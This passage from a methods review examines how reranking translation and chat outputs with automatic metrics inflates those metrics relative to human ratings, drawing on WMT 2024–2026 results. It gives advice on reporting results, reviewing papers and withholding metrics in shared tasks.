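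The choice of metric also mattered in 2022. Reranking the larger model's samples with either of two versions of COMET-QE lowered its rating, to 4.05 with one and 3.44 with the other. The two studies also differ in pool size, sampling method, baseline and languages, and Kovacs and colleagues didn't have people rate translations chosen by BLEURT. A proper test of the fluency explanation would keep the metric and pool size fixed and vary only the generator, over a range that includes current models.

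In Tan and colleagues' Japanese results, human ratings rose with the pool size, which is a reason not to dismiss single metrics for modern language models. However, their baseline was one random sample, which is easier to beat than greedy decoding.

More recent data suggest that the usual metrics are poor at distinguishing between translations now that most are good. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* randomly selected eight systems' translations of each source text from WMT25 and compared various rankings of them with the human scores. From English to Chinese, the best of six standard metrics had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.05 with the human scores. A language-model judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, reached 0.22 when it compared the translations in pairs, in both orders, and they were ranked by number of wins. From English to Russian, the figures were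 0.09 and 0.31.

If scores and quality are jointly normal, a Kendall correlation τ corresponds to an ordinary correlation of sin(πτ/2). Using the best metric to choose one of eight Chinese translations would then raise the human score by about 0.12 standard deviations, and using the judge would raise it by about 0.49. A gain of 0.12 would be very hard to detect in a study of ordinary size.

Noise in the human scores lowers all these correlations, for the judge as well as the metrics. The comparison may still be somewhat unfair to the metrics, because the WMT25 organisers had used MetricX and a CometKiwi model to help decide which systems people would rate, and some of the systems had used such metrics to choose their output. Both practices would make the metrics' scores less informative on these translations, even if fluency had no effect.

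### Automatic and human rankings at WMT, 2024 to 2026

Translation competitions compare automatic and human rankings across many systems and languages. Pombal and colleagues tested MINTADJUST on Tower-v2, a reranked system. In 2024, Tower-v2 led the automatic ranking in every language pair, but not all the human rankings.

In 2025, Shy-hunyuan-MT, built on a language model with 7 billion parameters, came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but Kocmi and colleagues report that human raters ranked it considerably lower. The raters preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won in 14 language pairs. Shy-hunyuan-MT was still a good system for its size, and was among the winners in 10 language pairs when compared only with other small open models.

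Reranking is not a good explanation for this gap. The organisers' summary of the entries lists fine-tuning, preference training and elaborate data filtering for Shy-hunyuan-MT, but neither MBR decoding nor selection by a quality estimator. If using metrics to build the system inflated its automatic scores, it probably did so through the training data or the preference training.

Reranked systems can also score well with human raters. Algharb, which used both MBR decoding and quality estimation, received the top human ranking for English-to-Chinese translation. When Zouhar and colleagues had annotators rate English-to-Japanese translations three at a time, Algharb scored 82.6, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 83.2 and slightly above a professional translator's 81.3.

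The automatic ranking also affected which systems human raters saw. There were 60 systems in 2025, too many to rate in every language, so the organisers used a combination of five automatic scores to choose about 18 per language pair. They reserved eight places for small open models and gave the rest to the highest-scoring systems left. An entry that had optimised those metrics was therefore more likely to be rated by humans, and could take the place of a better entry with lower scores.

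Two of the five scores came from language models using GEMBA-ESA, a method in which a model marks the errors in a translation and rates it from 0 to 100. The organisers hoped this would reduce the advantage of reranked systems, but some entrants had used GEMBA-ESA as a reward in training, so it was not a held-out metric for them.

The 2026 organisers changed the procedure. Kocmi (2026), in *WMT26 General MT shared task*, announced that people would evaluate every system, with no cuts based on automatic metrics. Under the task description (WMT, 2026), the organisers may still exclude broken systems and, if there are far too many entries, the worst of the large or closed ones. In the same description, they promise a side-by-side rating method and no preliminary ranking based on automatic scores.

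Entrants still report automatic scores of their own. In *North Small Translate*, Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) describe Cohere's entry, which avoided MBR decoding and similar techniques to give what they call "a clean performance". But they had used GEMBA-ESA to filter the model's training data and a language-model judge as a reward. The paper discloses that its lead author is also an organiser of the competition.

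On GEMBA-ESA, their model scores 83.6, compared with 76.5 for Command A+, a general model built on the same foundation. On xCOMET, it scores 80.6, slightly below Command A+ at 81.0. The two metrics' scores come from different test sets, so comparing the metrics is only suggestive, but a 7-point gain on one and a small loss on the other are a good reason to wait for human ratings.

WMT (2026) scheduled its conference for 28–29 October, and in August *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) listed the findings paper as forthcoming, with the subtitle *Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale*. A human ranking of all the entries removes the automatic filter, but it still compares whole systems, which differ in their generators and training data as well as in how they choose an output. A team that wants to know what its reranker contributed needs human ratings of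 its own system with and without the reranker.

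## Reporting a reranked system, and reading a report that leaves the checks out

A developer who has tested a reranker on held-out metrics and with human raters has to present the results so that readers can tell which scores the reranker learned to raise. Most of this information fits in one table.

### A model results table

The numbers below are invented. They describe a chatbot that samples 15 candidates per message and has a reranker trained on BLEU. The test set has 500 messages, and people rated every row.

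| Output | BLEU (optimised) | ROUGE-2 (held out, word overlap) | Reward model (held out, learned) | Words per reply | Human rating, 1–5 (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default decoding | 6.0 | 5.0 | 0.10 | 8 | 2.50 (2.40–2.60) |
| Random choice from the pool | 7.5 | 5.3 | 0.05 | 11 | 2.45 (2.35–2.55) |
| Reranker | 11.0 | 6.4 | 0.20 | 12 | 2.70 (2.60–2.80) |
| Oracle choice by BLEU | 19.0 | 10.5 | 0.25 | 13 | 2.80 (2.70–2.90) |
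| A second person's answer | 9.0 | 6.0 | 0.90 | 13 | 4.10 (4.00–4.20) |

Default decoding is what users would get without the reranker. A reranker that beats random choice but not this row isn't worth deploying.

The reranker's selection accounts for only 3.5 of the 5.0 BLEU points gained. Picking a sampled reply at random already raises BLEU from 6.0 to 7.5, as the random-choice row shows, probably because the sampled replies are longer.

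The oracle row shows how much a better predictor of BLEU could improve the system. The reranker has captured only 30% of the possible BLEU gain over random choice, but raters give the oracle's choices 2.80, so even a perfect predictor of BLEU would add just 0.10 to the current rating. The developer should look for a better training target instead.

The last row has to be a second person's answer, because the reference would get a perfect BLEU score against itself. Here the reranker scores two BLEU points above the person, but raters score it 1.4 points below, so its BLEU score isn't evidence of near-human quality. A human answer isn't always an upper limit, though. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that some translation systems now surpass the human reference on measures of accuracy. It also reports that the ranking of systems changed with the rating method, which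 is a reason to give each quality, such as coherence or engagement, its own column.

The table should include an interval for the difference between the reranker and the default. Both rows cover the same messages, so this interval can exclude zero even though the separate intervals touch at 2.60. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1.2, the gain of 0.20 has an interval of 0.09 to 0.31. For other measures, the developer can resample whole prompts with all their candidates. Landesberg did this 1,000 times and got an interval of 18.9% to 23.3% for the judge whose recovery was 21.0%.

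### What to disclose beside the table

Readers need the pool size, the sampling settings and the rule for breaking ties. In Landesberg's main test, at least two candidates shared the top score in 99% of the pools. If the software takes the first of the tied candidates, and the pool is in order of probability, much of the apparent reranking comes from the generator's own ranking.

The developer should also say where the reranker's training pools came from and who or what produced the references or labels. The paper should list every metric that influenced the system and give the number of versions tried.

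A report can easily understate how much computation reranking takes. Generating a pool of 15 candidates takes up to 15 times as much computation as generating a single reply. Minimum Bayes risk decoding then needs 210 comparisons for 15 candidates and 16,256 for 128. A row in the results table for a larger generator with the same computing budget would show whether it makes better use of that budget.

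If one of the columns comes from a language-model judge, the report needs to give more than the model's name. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) provides 45 questions for documenting a judge, arranged on five cards: context, evaluation criteria, prototyping, pipeline and evaluation. The pipeline card covers the model's version and date of access, the full prompt, whether the judge scores outputs one at a time or compares them, how its answers become a score, and the cost. The version matters because companies can update or withdraw a model without notice, yet some papers specify only "ChatGPT".

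On the prototyping card, the developer reports which models, prompts and settings they tried, and the results. This is especially important for a reranked system, because a developer who tries ten judge prompts and keeps the one that gives the reranker the biggest lead has selected on the reported score, even if the judge played no part in choosing outputs.

Chehbouni and colleagues also want developers to retest a judge for each new use, on a random sample plus difficult cases. For a reranker, the difficult cases should include outputs it chose from large pools, where exploited errors are most likely.

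None of the 45 questions asks directly whether the judge, or a related one, was used to choose the outputs it is scoring or to train the system that produced them. The closest one asks about the judge's function and lists data, training and evaluation among the options. Developers of reranked systems should add a direct question, because a judge can be thoroughly documented and still not be independent.

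### Reading the SQUARE reranking table

In *SQUARE*, Roh, Ahn and colleagues (2026) published a reranking table with both random and oracle rows. They were testing a small scoring module based on a simulated quantum circuit. For the table, the language model FLAN-T5 generated eight responses to each of 120 test instructions, and each scorer picked one per instruction. All the scorers used the same features from another language model, BERT.

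| Selector | BLEU (0–1) | ROUGE-L | Target score | Found the best candidate | Interaction score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 0.0193 | 0.1749 | 0.2066 | 16.6% | 0.4991 |
| Small neural network | 0.0215 | 0.1861 | 0.2149 | 20.8% | 0.4917 |
| SQUARE, circuit output only | 0.0211 | 0.1775 | 0.2128 | 19.2% | 0.5222 |
| SQUARE, circuit output and original features | 0.0246 | 0.1895 | 0.2224 | 24.2% | 0.5032 |
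| Oracle choice by target score | 0.0288 | 0.2622 | 0.2861 | 100% | 0.5662 |

The small neural network raises BLEU by 11% over random choice, while the interaction score falls from 0.4991 to 0.4917. The interaction score is not a held-out check, so its fall does not show that the network raised BLEU at the expense of quality.

The column definitions don't support that. The scorers learned to predict the target score, which is 85% ROUGE similarity to a reference answer and 15% interaction score, so the interaction score was not held out. The interaction score is a fixed formula, mostly sines and cosines of the BERT features, that Roh and colleagues wrote to test whether a scorer could learn relationships between features. They state that it is not an external judgment of response quality. BLEU was not part of the target, but it measures word overlap with the same references as ROUGE, so its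 rise adds little independent evidence.

The fall in the interaction score is also well within the noise. Roh and colleagues don't give an interval for it, but the table allows a rough estimate. Always choosing the candidate with the highest interaction score would give 0.6890, which is 0.190 above random choice. If the scores are roughly normal, the best of eight candidates is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the standard deviation within a pool is about 0.13. Over 120 pools, that gives a standard error of 0.012, so the interval around the change of −0.0074 runs from about −0.031 to 0.017.

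The same method gives a standard error of about 0.005 for the target score, so the network's gain of 0.008 is not clearly different from zero, even though the network was trained on this score. The network found the best candidate in 25 of the 120 pools, and random choice would find it in about 20. Chance is higher than one in eight because several candidates tie for best in 11 pools. Without an interval for BLEU, the 11% rise is not established either.

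The version of SQUARE that also uses the original features has a stronger result, with a gain on the target score of about three standard errors. It probably learned something about the target, though it captured only a fifth of the gain available to the oracle. It is uncertain whether it learned more than the neural network. Roh and colleagues estimate the difference in finding the best candidate at 3.3 percentage points, with an interval from −3.3 to 10. They conclude that the two are roughly equal and claim no improvement in perceived quality, which is as much as the data can support.

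A separate runtime test of SQUARE shows why reports should measure computation by time rather than parameter count. SQUARE had 180 trainable parameters and a neural network had 776, but SQUARE's simulated circuit took 11 milliseconds per example, compared with 0.006 milliseconds for the network. A version that runs without the simulator is much faster, though still slower than a small network.

### When a paper reports only optimised metrics

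If a paper has no random row, held-out metric or human ratings, a reviewer should start by tracing how each reported metric could have influenced the selection. The method section usually covers the obvious ways, such as using the metric to choose outputs at test time or to order the training pairs. Other uses, such as filtering the training data or picking a checkpoint, tend to be in the appendix.

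When a metric is used to choose the outputs, its score is almost certain to rise, so the gain is weak evidence of better quality. A gain in BLEU against unseen references shows that the reranker learned something.

Next, the reviewer should look for the random-choice row. Without it, nobody can separate the effect of selection from that of sampling. Authors can add the row with little extra work because they already have the candidates. If a metric was used directly to choose the outputs, the reviewer can also estimate how much selection automatically raises its score from the pool size and the metric's standard deviation within a pool.

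Then the reviewer should read outputs beyond those printed in the paper. A useful sample is 50 random inputs on which the reranker changed the output, with the two versions in random order and the scores hidden. Adding the 20 outputs with the largest metric gains makes it easier to find errors in the metric that the reranker exploited. Common faults include padding, stock questions, copied input and text in the wrong language. A clean sample doesn't rule out rarer faults, since one that affects 5% of changed outputs would be absent from a random 50 about 8% of the time.

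The last step is to ask for one measure that was not used in development and whose errors are likely to differ from those of the metrics that were. A blind human comparison is best. Without one, researchers who select outputs with a learned metric could report chrF or BLEU along with output length, and those who train a system on BLEU could report a learned metric.

If the authors can't provide any of this, the paper may still support a narrower claim. When two rerankers choose from the same pools and were trained on the same target, the one that scores higher on new references has learned that target better, provided the gap exceeds the noise. This can be a sound result about training methods even if the target doesn't measure quality.

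Comparing two systems on a metric is unreliable if one used that metric more directly than the other. A system that selects outputs with COMET will usually score higher on COMET than one that selects with BLEURT, whichever produces better translations. Whether or not the comparison is fair, a reviewer can ask the authors to replace "improves response quality" with "raises BLEU", or the name of whichever metric they used.

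### Common defences

Authors may reply that the metric is standard in their field and that readers need it to compare the paper with earlier work. That justifies reporting it, but not reporting it alone. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026) calls a metric statistically aligned if it correlates with human ratings, and strategically aligned if it resists changes that add no relevant information to the text. It proposes testing reference-based metrics for both, and for whether their scores fall when a text loses information.

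Researchers usually check only a metric's correlation with human judgments. A metric can therefore become standard without anyone knowing how it behaves when used to pick the highest-scoring outputs, as a reranker does for every input.

The cost of human studies is a more serious objection, but a basic test can be small. Detecting a 60–40 preference takes about 200 choices, or a little over three hours' work at one minute each. Reusing existing ratings can reduce the cost further. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* reused the WMT25 scores, though the translations they rated came from different systems and so probably varied more than a pool from one generator. Authors who can't afford even this can make a smaller claim, as Roh and colleagues did.

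A third defence is that all the metrics rose together. This is good evidence if the metrics come from different families, none of them influenced the system, and output length stayed the same. Using only word-overlap metrics, or only learned ones, doesn't meet the first condition.

Agreement among automatic metrics can be misleading. Tower-v2 led every automatic ranking at WMT 2024 but not every human one. It made its final choice of translations with COMET, but according to Pombal and colleagues, the organisers based their automatic ranking on two other metrics, MetricX and a version of CometKiwi.

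### Keeping metrics back in shared tasks

In a shared task, organisers score every team's output on the same test set. If they held some metrics back from the teams, as Pombal and colleagues suggest, independent evaluation could become the default.

The argument for withholding part of an evaluation is that teams could otherwise optimize for it. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) points out that shared tasks usually announce the task and format well in advance, so a strong result may reflect engineering for that task and format. WMT (2025) announced that a panel of language-model judges would produce its automatic ranking, "to minimize the metric bias", but some teams had trained with the same judging method.

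Some competitions already hide test cases. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) compares teams' public scores with their scores on hidden scenarios in a contest for AI agents. For planning, the rank correlation between the two was 0.62. For execution, the public ranking predicted the hidden ranking no better than a random order would. The paper recommends using hidden evaluation from the start, not just in the final phase.

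Hidden test cases expose systems that have adapted too closely to the public ones, but the organisers have to hide the metric itself to expose a reranker that exploits the metric's errors.

Even a hidden metric helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the metrics teams can use. If a public metric trained on similar data makes the same mistakes, a team can benefit from them without access to the hidden metric. Pombal and colleagues conclude that banning the evaluation metrics from training is not enough unless organisers understand how the metrics are related.

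Combining several metrics doesn't remove this problem. In most language pairs, the preliminary WMT25 ranking by Kocmi and colleagues gave equal weight to three scores from trained metrics and two from language-model judges. These are the scores of two systems for English to Egyptian Arabic, with higher values better in every row:

| Score | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CometKiwi | 0.658 | 0.552 |
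| MetricX | −5.7 | −7.6 |
| xCOMET | 0.388 | 0.267 |
| Judge: Command A | 76.3 | 79.5 |
| Judge: GPT-4.1 | 75.0 | 84.5 |

All three trained metrics favoured Shy-hunyuan-MT, while both judges favoured Gemini. The combined ranking put Shy-hunyuan-MT first and Gemini eighth, although human raters preferred Gemini across the whole competition. Averaging within each type of metric before combining the types would have narrowed the gap, because three related metrics would no longer have outweighed two judges. For the same reason, organisers who hold out metrics would do better to hold out a whole type than one metric of each type.

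Pombal and colleagues also suggest that metrics could detect when a system is exploiting them, perhaps by estimating their own uncertainty. Testing such a metric would require human ratings of many systems optimised for metrics, and few datasets contain such ratings.
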